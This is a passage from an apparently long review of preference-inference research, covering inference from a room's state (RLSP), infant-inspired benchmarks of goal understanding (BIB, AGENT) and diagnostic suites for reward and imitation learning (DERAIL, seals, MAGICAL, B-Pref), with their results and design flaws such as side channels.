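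RLSP passes this test despite making a mistake. It infers that Alice wants the train to run and also that she dislikes having batteries around, because the two preferences explain the room almost equally well. When the researchers withheld the starting state, RLSP gave a very slightly positive weight to the train losing charge, yet the robot still delivered the battery, apparently mainly to get rid of it. In a room with a rubbish bin, the robot might have thrown the battery away instead, which would have exposed the error.

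The researchers also tuned the balance between the stated reward and the added one for every method. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) reran these rooms in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*. They knew that the stated reward alone led to bad behaviour, so they raised the weight of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. A robot in a real home would not have this information. The passes are good evidence that RLSP usually learns which things matter, but not that it learns how much a vase matters compared with the job.

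### From grids to simulated robots

RLSP has to account for every possible state, so it is practical only in small worlds. Deep RLSP, a version by Lindner and colleagues, instead uses neural networks to sample likely pasts. It simulates backwards from the observed state, then forwards from the point it reached, using the behaviour that its current guess at the reward would produce. If the forward run breaks a vase that is whole in the observed state, the guess must be wrong, and the method lowers the reward for broken vases.

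The tests used simulated robots: a pendulum to keep upright, a two-legged "cheetah" that runs, and a one-legged hopper. The learner received snapshots of an expert robot but not its actions. The table gives the average true reward over three runs when the learner had a single snapshot. "Match the snapshot" is a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling the snapshot.

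| Task | Expert trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Match the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simple method does best on three of the four tasks. The snapshots include the speed of every joint, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of what running involves, leaving little to reconstruct about the past. Running is therefore a poor test of this idea. The pendulum is a better test, but the spread of Deep RLSP's scores on it is consistent with one success and two failures.

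From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, with occasional falls, while matching the snapshot produced nothing similar. This is the strongest result, but the researchers judged it by watching videos because the skill had no true reward to score it against.

In the original rooms, Deep RLSP behaved just as RLSP had. Matching the snapshot failed to protect the vase only because the feature counted broken vases. The snapshot contained none, so the method gave the feature no weight. Lindner and colleagues expect that the method would have protected the vase if the feature had counted unbroken ones, so the designer's choice of feature can determine whether a method passes the test.

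Household robotics uses a looser form of the idea. In *My House, My Rules* (2021), a robot uses the arrangement of a user's home, and of the homes of people with similar tastes, to predict where the user would put new objects. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) makes this prediction from a room's current arrangement and earlier ones.

### What the learner must already know

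RLSP needs a value for *T*, the length of the past. If *T* is too small, Alice has had time for only one or two moves, which could have served many goals. If *T* is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence. In the two-route case, three separate crossings would reduce the belief that Alice doesn't care from 11 percent to 0.2 percent. But tasks become harder to infer, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests little interest in apples.

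Shah and colleagues say that RLSP's performance degrades gracefully when *T* is wrong, to roughly what the stated reward alone would achieve. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP highly sensitive to *T*. Both descriptions fit the results, but in the apples scenario, the stated reward alone gives the robot no reason to pick any apples.

Chandra and colleagues' own method considers pasts of every length. It also doesn't assume that the person has just finished when the learner sees the room. Under that assumption, a robot that arrived halfway through redecorating would treat the dust sheets as part of the design. The method traces paths backwards from the snapshot, as graphics software traces light back from a camera. It needs about 10 sampled paths per goal, compared with more than 300,000 in earlier work, and its conclusions correlated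 strongly with the judgements of 200 people. But it assumes that the person has a single goal from a known list, so it couldn't replace RLSP in a room where Alice wants to reach a door and also keep her vase.

The starting state matters less than the length of the past. In the main results, the learner was given the room's exact starting state. When the researchers made every starting state equally likely, RLSP still passed every room it had passed before, though with weaker weights in several. It also stopped giving carpets an unwarranted positive weight, because many of the newly possible pasts didn't involve crossing one.

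Knowledge of how the world works is harder to do without. A learner that didn't know dust settles by itself would see a dusty vase and conclude that Alice wanted it dusty. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn how the world works from a single state, so a real robot would have to learn it while acting.

RLSP also assumes that somebody shaped the room. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), reviewing how people interpret physical traces, treat whether anyone did as a separate question that people must answer first. From infancy, people associate order with a person's presence, but not when gravity or another natural force could have produced it. In the two-route case, if there is an even chance that nobody has ever crossed the room, the belief that Alice minds breakage rises only to 48 percent, instead of 89.

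RLSP can also miss things people want. People want oxygen in the air, but they did nothing to put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want it. Lindner and colleagues add the case of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The method also assumes one person, while most homes reflect compromises among several.

### The vase that Alice would never have reached

In the last test room, the vase stands far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her door, but directly in the robot's way. Suppose going through it would have added 10 steps to her walk. The vase then survives with probability 0.99995 if she doesn't care about it, and with probability 0.993 even if a broken vase is worth +5 to her, so the learner still gives each of its three hypotheses a probability of about one third. RLSP likewise gives broken vases a weight near zero, so the robot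 walks over the vase.

The 2019 paper counts this as a failure and presents it as a limitation of the method. The 2021 paper describes the same room as a demonstration of what can't be learned, and treats a weight near zero as the correct result. The 2021 verdict is better for a test of preference inference because it judges the inference rather than the robot's behaviour. The two penalty methods that "pass" this room would have protected the vase just as carefully if Alice had hated it.

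This makes the room a useful control. Only the vase's position relative to Alice's route differs from the first room, so a learner that relies on evidence should give different answers in the two rooms, while one with a built-in habit of protecting vases will give the same answer in both. That habit may well be a good one for a household robot, but a robot that follows it isn't inferring preferences from the state of the room.

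A single weight isn't enough to score the control properly, because a weight of zero could mean either that Alice doesn't care or that the learner can't tell whether she does, and the robot should behave differently in the two cases. The dice on the rocket's windscreen raised the same problem. Shah and colleagues outline a variant of RLSP that keeps a range of plausible weights, which would let a robot detect its uncertainty and ask Alice. The variant was slower and noisier in early trials, so they didn't pursue it.

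The correct answer also depends on the information the learner has. When every starting state is equally likely, RLSP avoids breaking the far vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door, where her shortest route would have gone through the vase. This is a reasonable inference from incomplete information, even though Alice never made that journey. A designer therefore has to work out the correct answer from exactly the information the learner receives.

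Newer tests don't always include such controls. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave language-model agents 205 simple requests with unstated requirements that the agents could discover from their surroundings, such as checking a backup before deleting files. Every scenario contains a hidden requirement, so the test can't show whether an agent would also recognise a request that has none. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios, though stronger models have appeared since.

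In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 people pictures of rooms in which a pile of cookie crumbs was the only trace of a visitor, and asked which of three corners the visitor had been heading for. They deliberately included 5 rooms, out of 23, where the crumbs were equally compatible with all three corners. They also made sure that choosing the corner nearest the crumbs, or drawing a straight line from the door through them, wouldn't always work. People's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of a model that reconstructs the visitor's path, and people were unsure in the same rooms where the model's answers were uncertain.

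## The infant experiments: does a machine expect people to keep their preferences?

The adults who looked at pictures of cookie crumbs could say which corner a visitor had been heading for. Babies can't answer such questions, so developmental psychologists time how long they look at an event. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although they had already seen many reaches to the left. They apparently expected the hand to go for the same toy rather than the same place.

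Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. Familiarisation scenes set up an expectation, and the baby then sees one ending that fits it and one that doesn't. In a good design, the ending that doesn't fit looks more like the familiarisation scenes, so if the baby looks at it longer, that can't just be because the picture is unfamiliar.

### From looking time to a score

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns this method into a test for machines. The world is a 10-by-10 grid seen from above, and the demonstrator and objects are simple coloured shapes. In each episode, the learner is shown eight familiarisation scenes and then a test scene with two alternative endings. As the test scene plays, the learner predicts the demonstrator's next move or the next video frame, and the size of its error is the measure of its surprise.

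Gandhi and colleagues use the learner's error at the worst-predicted step of each ending, because averaging over all steps gave lower scores. The learner gets a pair of endings right if its error is larger for the unexpected one, so guessing scores 50 percent. The five task sets have 1,000 episodes each.

| Task set | Familiarisation scenes | Less surprising ending | More surprising ending |
|---|---|---|---|
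| Preference | Demonstrator goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | Goes to that object in its new place | Goes to the other object in the old place |
| Multi-agent | Goes to the same object in varying places | A newcomer goes to the other object | The original demonstrator goes to the other object |
| Inaccessible goal | Goes to the same object in varying places | Goes to the other object when barriers seal off the usual one | Goes to the other object although the usual one is within reach |
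| Efficient action | Takes a short path around a barrier | Takes the new shortest path after the barrier moves or disappears | Takes a needlessly long path |
| Instrumental action | Fetches a key to remove a barrier, then goes to the object | Goes straight to the object when no barrier blocks it | Fetches the key anyway |

Learners can train on 28,000 simpler episodes before the test, all with expected endings. When a training episode includes two objects, both are very close to the demonstrator. A learner therefore sees consistent preferences in one set of training episodes and longer walks in another, and has to combine them in the test.

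### Ruling out place and distance

A demonstrator that goes to a red object eight times may prefer it, or it may be returning to a favourite spot or going to whatever is nearest. The preference task set separates the first two explanations by swapping the objects' positions before the test. A learner that predicts the demonstrator will return to the same place gets every pair wrong and scores 0.

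Gandhi and colleagues controlled for distance by varying the positions so that the preferred object wasn't consistently nearer or farther away. A learner that always expects the demonstrator to go to the nearest object therefore scores about 50, and only a learner that keeps track of the preferred object can score close to 100.

The multi-agent set adds a second demonstrator. Eight choices by one demonstrator shouldn't create a strong expectation about a newcomer, because one agent's preferences are little evidence of another's. The table shows one of two kinds of comparison. In the other, both demonstrators go to the original one's preferred object, and the newcomer's choice should be more surprising than the original demonstrator's. Both kinds matter because a learner that finds every newcomer surprising would get this comparison right but the one in the table wrong.

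### What the first networks learned

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks. Two use behavioural cloning to predict the next move. One of these averages a random sample of the demonstrator's earlier moves, and the other processes the moves in order. The third predicts the next video frame. The table gives the percentage of pairs each network got right.

| Task set | Averaged moves | Moves in order | Video frames |
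|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficient action | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Instrumental action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 |

The first network's score of 26.3 is more informative than a score near 50 would be, because it shows that the network had learned to predict a return to the same place. The other two predicted a move to the nearer object in about 70 percent of trials. All three had done well on the training episodes, which suggests that they learned something about preferences when the objects were close but couldn't apply it to longer walks.

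The better scores in the lower rows don't show much understanding of goals either. On the instrumental tasks, all three networks scored about 99 when there was no barrier, but between 47 and 63 when a barrier sometimes blocked the object. Predicting that the demonstrator will go straight to the object is enough to score well only when there is no barrier.

### What the babies did

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed clear examples of these tasks to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The infants looked longer when the demonstrator switched to a different object, in a first experiment with 24 infants (p = 0.040) and a second with 48 (p = 0.049). The statistical evidence was weak both times, but the result agrees with many earlier studies. The infants also looked longer when an efficient demonstrator began taking needless detours.

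The infants showed no reliable difference on the multi-agent, inaccessible-goal or instrumental tasks. This doesn't prove that they lack the relevant expectations. An earlier study found that infants of 9 and 13 months tie preferences to a particular person. In the newer experiment, the newcomer appeared in only one of the two endings, so it may have attracted attention just by being new. Still, nobody has shown that 11-month-olds can do what a machine that scores 99 on these tasks does with the same scenes.

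Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants'. The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while a hypothetical learner that is never surprised would be only 0.14 away. The comparison is only limited evidence against the networks, because the infants showed no reliable surprise on four of the six tests.

### The model that solved the benchmark

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, took the opposite approach and built most of the needed knowledge into the model. In the model, each demonstrator has its own preferences among objects and its own level of efficiency. It picks a reachable goal according to those preferences, then chooses its moves by the Boltzmann formula. The model also includes a planner and the exact rules of the grid, such as the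 penalty for a diagonal step and how keys work. Its input is the position of everything in the scene rather than the video.

A simple version with two objects shows how this works. If the learner initially treats every strength of preference as equally likely, and the demonstrator has chosen the same object *n* times in a row, the probability that it will do so again is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After eight familiarisation scenes, the probability is 9/10. For a newcomer, who has no history, it is 1/2. One of the model's measures of surprise is how far its belief about the demonstrator's goal shifts during the test scene. If the ending makes the goal certain, the shifts are as follows.

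| Ending | Shift in belief |
|---|---|
| Original demonstrator goes to its usual object | 0.1 |
| Newcomer goes to either object | 0.5 |
| Original demonstrator goes to the other object | 0.9 |
| Original demonstrator goes to the other object because the usual one is out of reach | 0 |

These numbers give the right order for the preference, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks. The full model also measures how much its estimate of the demonstrator's efficiency changes and how improbable each observation is. It combines the three measures using weights tuned on artificial examples.

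*Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold) used a video transformer, a neural network that relates frames across a whole video. Around the same time, *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, a neural network that represents each scene as objects and the spatial relations between them.

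| Task set | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient action | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Instrumental action | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

Bortoletto and colleagues refused to compare IRENE with the Bayesian model because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had tuned its measure of surprise on examples similar to the test. That is a fair reason not to rank the two models by score. But the Bayesian model's advantage on preferences is more likely to come from its built-in assumption that demonstrators have lasting preferences for objects than from its direct access to positions, since IRENE also used the positions, shapes and colours supplied with the videos and still scored at chance. The Bayesian result is therefore good evidence that such built-in assumptions are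 enough to solve the benchmark, but it doesn't show how a machine could learn them.

Both neural networks average about 75 percent over the five task sets, but their results on the two sets most relevant here are almost opposite. The video transformer tracks preferences fairly well but doesn't associate them with a particular demonstrator. Hein and Diepold also found that it tended to exploit peculiarities of its training data.

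IRENE's results are harder to interpret. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the model ties preferences to specific demonstrators, yet its score on the preference set is no better than guessing. A version that received only the relations between adjacent objects scored 98.2 on the multi-agent set and 49.8 on preferences. Preferences may be easier to detect in the multi-agent scenes, where the objects' positions vary from the start. The network may also be reacting to the newcomer rather than to its choice. Separate scores for the two kinds of multi-agent comparison would help distinguish these explanations.

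### Obstacles and effort in AGENT

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) built a related benchmark, *AGENT*, from 8,400 short 3D animations with walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. They validated it with adults, whose average surprise ratings were higher for the surprising ending in every sampled pair. Individual adults ranked 91 percent of pairs correctly. A Bayesian model with a built-in planner and physics simulator reached 96 percent, and a neural network reached 90 percent.

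The network's score on preferences depended heavily on where the obstacles were. In some test scenes, the less preferred object was behind the harder obstacle, and the network got every pair right. When both objects were equally hard to reach, it scored only 57 percent in one version and 67 percent in another. Shu and colleagues concluded that it had learned to expect the demonstrator to avoid the hard obstacle. The placement of the obstacles was a side channel, an unintended clue that lets a learner score well without inferring preferences.

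AGENT also tests whether a learner can infer a preference from effort. The demonstrator crosses a medium obstacle to reach one object but gives up on a medium obstacle in front of another. When both objects appear together for the first time, the learner should expect the demonstrator to choose the object it crossed the obstacle to reach. As with the longer walk to the far café, the evidence is the effort the demonstrator accepts. *Dangerous Ground* found that infants aged 12 to 15 months make a similar inference from the danger someone accepts to reach a goal.

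Shu and colleagues trained the two models on three of AGENT's four scenarios and tested them on the one left out. The Bayesian model averaged 94 percent and the network 71 percent. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT too, but found the results extremely hard to reproduce without the original code.

### Newer vision-language models

The benchmark scores above come from models built between 2021 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current general-purpose models can do. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, compared more recent vision-language models with people on a task inspired by Woodward's and found limits in how well the models predicted human behaviour. Labs have released stronger models since.

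Their own training experiments include a control that the Baby Intuitions Benchmark lacks. A person who has gone to a cake should follow the cake when it swaps places with a bag, but an inanimate object such as a suitcase should repeat its earlier movement. Always predicting a move to the same item therefore fails on half the examples. With 320 training examples, a network that received the label "animate" or "inanimate" reached perfect accuracy after 100 passes through the data. A network without the label reached only about 80 percent after 1,000 passes, although it could have learned the distinction from the examples.

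### What surprise measures

Comparing two endings shows only which one surprises the learner more, so a learner that gives the preferred object a probability of 51 percent can get the same score as one that gives it 99 percent. The score also doesn't show what caused the surprise. Research on whether video models understand physics has started to address this second problem. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) marks where and when a physical violation becomes visible, then compares the model's errors only in that part of the video. The same approach would suit the multi-agent task, where surprise should depend on which object the newcomer chooses, not on the newcomer's first appearance.

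Even a learner that is surprised for the right reason may not know how to help. One that correctly expects Alice to stop at the doughnut shop again could still bring her the wrong lunch. Similarly, a learner does well on the inaccessible-goal task if it isn't surprised when the demonstrator settles for the second-best object, but a helper who understood the preference would try to remove the barrier.

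## DERAIL: a set of small tests that each isolate one weakness

A good overall score can hide a fault, as it did for the network in AGENT that avoided hard obstacles. DERAIL (Diagnostic Environments for Reward and Imitation Learning) is a suite of nine very small tasks, and a failure on any of them should have one likely cause. It tests algorithms that learn from people, whether they infer a reward function or just copy behaviour.

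Freire and colleagues compare the tasks to unit tests in software. A programmer can check an online shop by placing an order from start to finish, but if the order fails, the cause could be anywhere in the program. A unit test runs one small piece of the program, such as the function that adds up the prices. It is quick, and a failure shows which piece is faulty, though a pass is weak evidence that the whole shop works.

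Freire and colleagues set three requirements. Isolation means each task tests one thing, either an ability or the absence of a known fault. Parsimony means each task is as simple as possible, so that it suits many algorithms and runs fast enough to repeat many times. Coverage means the suite as a whole tests a broad range of abilities. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because narrow tasks catch only the faults somebody has thought of. They drew their tasks from their own experience and from published reports of bugs.

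### RiskyPath: a sure route and a gamble

In RiskyPath, an agent can take a sure route that reaches the goal in two steps, or a shortcut that reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise leads into a trap. Each turn at the goal earns 1 and each turn in the trap earns −100. The agent can't leave either, and an episode lasts five turns.

For a single turn, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 on average, while the end of the sure route is worth 1. The table gives totals for a whole episode, counting the reward of the agent's state at the start of each turn.

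| Path | Total reward | *e* raised to that total |
|---|---|---|
| Sure route | 3 | 20 |
| Gamble that succeeds | 4 | 55 |
| Gamble that fails | −400 | practically 0 |

The gamble averages −198, so nobody sensible would take it. But maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method from 2008, applies the Boltzmann formula to whole trajectories. Of these three paths, it gives the successful gamble a probability of 73 percent and the sure route 27 percent. Halving the successful gamble's weight to allow for the odds still leaves it ahead, at 58 percent. The method treats good luck as something the demonstrator can choose. This caused no error on the street with two cafés because every step there had a certain result.

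The size of the penalty hardly affects this calculation. A trap worth −1,000,000 would produce the same percentages, so the method can't attribute the demonstrator's consistent choice of the sure route to the danger of the trap. The method scored badly on RiskyPath, as Freire and colleagues expected. A corrected version from 2010, which evaluates each action by its average outcome, did well.

### EarlyTerm: the same world with the sign reversed

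EarlyTerm has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until ten steps have passed, or move to the third and end the episode early. In one version every step earns 1, so staying earns 10 and leaving at the first opportunity earns 2. In the other version every step earns −1, so the totals are −10 and −2.

The task tests for a fault in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) that Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues reported in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's moves from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner for moves that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. Several formulas can turn the discriminator's output into a reward. The reward after an episode ends is normally zero, so a formula that never gives a negative reward encourages the learner to keep going, and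 one that never gives a positive reward encourages it to stop, whatever the demonstrator wanted.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator goes straight to a goal two steps away. A learner that takes the first step, goes back, and then makes the whole trip collects about 37 percent more reward under the always-positive formula, although it wasted two steps.

### NoisyObs and InitShift: too much information and too little

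In NoisyObs, the agent starts in a corner of a 5-by-5 grid and earns reward for each turn it spends in the centre. It receives its two coordinates along with 20 numbers of random noise. A learner that can't pick out the coordinates may base its behaviour on coincidences in the noise.

InitShift is more relevant to preference inference. Its world is a tree that branches twice and ends in four leaves, worth 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The demonstrator starts at the root and always goes right twice, to the leaf worth 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where it can reach only the leaves worth 1 and −1. The demonstrations contain no evidence about which of these is better.

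Algorithms that attach rewards to actions did worse than random here. The demonstrator had always gone right, so they did too and got −1. Algorithms that attach rewards only to states did about as well as random guessing. A learner should conclude that the demonstrations don't provide enough information to decide, as with the vase that Alice would never have reached. But DERAIL scores only the reward a learner earns, so it gives no credit for detecting this.

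The other five tasks require the learner to make ten correct choices in a row, follow a curve, decide which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum, reach a goal in a large grid, and sort four numbers.

### Opposite failures and successful copies

Freire and colleagues tested two inverse reinforcement learning methods that suit only small worlds, and four more general algorithms: behavioural cloning, GAIL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and deep reinforcement learning from human preferences. AIRL resembles GAIL but is designed to recover a reward function. The preference algorithm learns from comparisons between short clips of its own behaviour. They ran each algorithm 15 times on every task it could handle, with different random starting conditions and mostly default settings. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and optimal behaviour gets 1.

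Three implementations of GAIL failed EarlyTerm in opposite ways. Two matched the expert when every step earned 1 and did worse than random when every step earned −1. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tested any of them on only one version could have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or doesn't work at all. On the curve-following task, one of the two implementations of AIRL came close to the expert and the other did worse than random. These results are strong evidence that testing one implementation of an algorithm doesn't show how well the algorithm works in general.

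Behavioural cloning tended to do either very well or very badly. It matched or nearly matched the expert on NoisyObs, the comparison of sums and the large grid, but was close to random on the curve and on sorting. Freire and colleagues suggest that it generalises badly to new situations, while algorithms that learn rewards are biased towards goal-directed behaviour. The large grid doesn't fit this explanation well, because behavioural cloning beat most of the other algorithms there even though most of the starting positions were new to it. The researchers think generalising may be easier when the positions and moves are whole numbers.

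The tasks that behavioural cloning solves can't show that a learner has inferred preferences, but they still serve their purpose of showing whether it copes with noise or many inputs. The amount of data probably helped behavioural cloning too. Each algorithm ran for 500,000 steps and had demonstrations of the same total length, and that much data makes it much easier to learn that the 20 noisy inputs are irrelevant.

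### A fault in the choice of questions

The task that requires ten correct choices in a row exposed a weakness in the preference algorithm. Each choice has two options, and the wrong one leads to a dead end, so random behaviour reaches the goal about once in 1,024 attempts. An algorithm that sees demonstrations can copy the path, but the preference algorithm has to find the path before anyone can tell it the path is good.

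The algorithm's training makes this harder because the clips it submits for comparison come from a policy trained to earn the reward it currently predicts. If the policy happens to reach an excellent new state, the predicted reward there is essentially random, so it is probably lower than for a fairly good state that the algorithm already knows. The policy then learns to avoid the new state, which stops appearing in the clips.

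The same problem had a strange effect in NoisyObs. On a 7-by-7 grid, the preference algorithm did better on average with 50 noisy inputs than with 5 or 500. Freire and colleagues suspect that some noise keeps the policy varied enough to explore. If they are right, the task doesn't isolate robustness to noise for this algorithm, because the noise also affects exploration.

They tried three changes. Training the policy more slowly helped modestly with the ten choices. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour helped more, but did badly on the curve and the large grid, perhaps because the learner explored too much. The best change, taking a random action one time in ten when recording clips, did about as well as the original or better on every task. This demonstrates well how quickly a small suite can test an idea, though the change was tested on the same tasks that revealed the fault.

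### Side channels

EarlyTerm isolates a problem that also affects much older tests. In CartPole, the learner has to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it has to drive a car up a hill, and the episode ends at the top. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for these algorithms, a learner can solve both by learning only whether each turn is good or bad. If turns are good, it should keep the pole up to prolong the episode, and if they are bad, it should reach the hilltop quickly to end it. The length of the episode is a side channel, like the placement of the obstacles in AGENT.

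Kostrikov and colleagues showed how large this effect can be on a simulated one-legged hopper. They used an untrained discriminator that gave the same answer for every move. The hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than behavioural cloning, without seeing any demonstrations, because it received a positive reward for every step it survived.

They proposed learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of setting it to zero. This removes the built-in preference for long or short episodes, but *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that it can fail when only some of the ways an episode can end count as success. According to the imitation documentation, the ending also still reveals information about the goal, and the fix only lets every algorithm exploit that information equally.

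The second objection is decisive for a test of preference inference, and the simple fix is to make every episode equally long. By default, the library blocks training GAIL, AIRL or the preference algorithm on episodes of varying length. Its documentation allows exceptions if researchers disclose the side channel. One example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if the robot falls over.

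DERAIL's tasks belong to a larger collection called seals. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes the other half of the collection as "renovated" versions of popular tests. These remove side channels such as episode boundaries and a visible score. A learner that sees a video game's screen, for example, could learn that a rising score is good without inferring anything from how people play. The renovated tests also give the learner information that the true reward depends on but the original test left out, such as a running robot's position.

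At first, seals only partly renovated the Atari games. Their episodes have constant length, but most of the games still show the score, according to seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*. A contributor later submitted a change that hides the score in seven games, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests*.

A learner can still succeed by copying after side channels are removed. In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) ran behavioural cloning on five of the renovated robot tasks. On the running "cheetah", in the same environment as the demonstrator, the learner scored 3,446, compared with the expert's 3,465.

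### MAGICAL: a different room for the test

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) changes the world between the demonstrations and the test. A robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace with coloured blocks and marked regions. In one of the eight tasks, it has to push every block that matches a region's colour into that region. In others, it has to line the blocks up or sort them into clusters.

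For each task, the learner gets ten human demonstrations, all from the same starting arrangement. The researchers then test it in up to seven kinds of new setting. These shift everything slightly, rearrange the workspace completely, change the blocks' colours, shapes or number, alter friction and motor strength, or combine these changes. All episodes of a task have the same length, so the learner can't get information from when an episode ends. A score of 0 means the robot did no better than it would by doing nothing, and 1 means perfect performance.

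| Setting | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Everything shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Completely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

On some tasks, the robot made the same movement wherever the relevant blocks were. In one, it had to remove the block whose colour didn't match its region, but it drove forwards in a similar arc every time. That arc would have earned partial credit in the original setting.

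Scoring each kind of change separately makes the failures easier to interpret. Colour changes were harder than shape changes, even on tasks where colour didn't matter. Training on several tasks at once lowered GAIL's score with new colours from 0.27 to 0.11. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to identify the task.

MAGICAL also avoids the problem in InitShift. Toyer and colleagues chose starting arrangements from which a person should be able to infer the goal well enough to handle the new settings, and ruled out obvious misreadings, such as thinking that colour matters. If a learner fails, the demonstrations are therefore not at fault. But the score measures only what the robot does, so the learner may have inferred the goal correctly and lacked the skill to push blocks along a new path.

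*XIRL* (2021) adds a change in body shape between demonstrators and learners, in a benchmark called x-MAGICAL. All of them must push three blocks into a zone, but different shapes suit different ways of pushing. A learner that copies the movements of a demonstrator with another shape may therefore fail even if the blocks are in the same places.

### What later suites found

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, checked how little some older tests vary between episodes. They recorded one successful series of actions in MountainCar and replayed it from 100 new starting positions. Although the replayed actions did not depend on the car's position, they scored an average of −104.87, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task.

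Their own benchmark, Labyrinth, uses different mazes for training and testing, and provides the best action for every square. The best of six methods reached the exit in 75 percent of the 5-by-5 training mazes but only 5 percent of the test mazes. Behavioural cloning with longer training and a stronger network reached it in 100 percent of the training mazes and 53 percent of the test mazes. Labyrinth is a hard test of generalisation but an easy test of preference inference, because the exit is marked in every maze and the demonstrator always wants to reach it.

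Larger robot models have had similar trouble. In LIBERO, a popular benchmark, a robot follows written instructions, such as to move an object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that success rates above 90 percent fell sharply when objects moved or the task changed slightly. On one set of tasks with new positions, the best of three models succeeded 38 percent of the time and the other two never did. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed seven things separately, including the camera angle and the robot's starting position, and found that success fell from 95 percent to below 30. It also found that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. This is its most worrying finding for preference inference, because the models were doing what people had usually wanted in that scene instead of what somebody had just asked for.

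Newer models handle some of these changes much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 percent success when the robot starts in a different position and 91.2 percent when the wording changes, but the method alone doesn't handle new camera angles or large rearrangements. *RageVLA* (2026) got the best results of any model of its type on LIBERO-PRO by placing every object at random in the training demonstrations. This separates what an object is from where it is, as swapping the ball and the bear did in Woodward's experiment.

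### The missing mistakes

No task in DERAIL tests whether a learner can cope with human error. The demonstrators are optimal or scripted, and the answers about clips come from the true reward. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour could pass the whole suite and still mistake a person's errors for what they want. MAGICAL's demonstrators are people, who presumably make mistakes, but the benchmark doesn't vary those mistakes or test whether the learner recognises them. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) goes a little further by training learners on a mixture of good and poor demonstrations in x-MAGICAL.

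*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) isolates errors in comparing clips. It starts with a simulated teacher who always prefers the better clip, then changes one thing at a time. One teacher chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and another gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. A short-sighted teacher counts each moment of a clip only 0.9 times as much as the next, so something ten steps before the end has about 35 percent of its full weight. Another teacher skips comparisons when both clips are poor, and the last calls clips equal when they are close in quality.

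The two algorithms tested often did badly with the teachers who could give wrong answers. On a difficult walking task, however, the teachers who skipped comparisons or called clips equal were more useful than the one who always picked a winner. Calling two clips about equally good can give true information about the reward that a forced choice hides.

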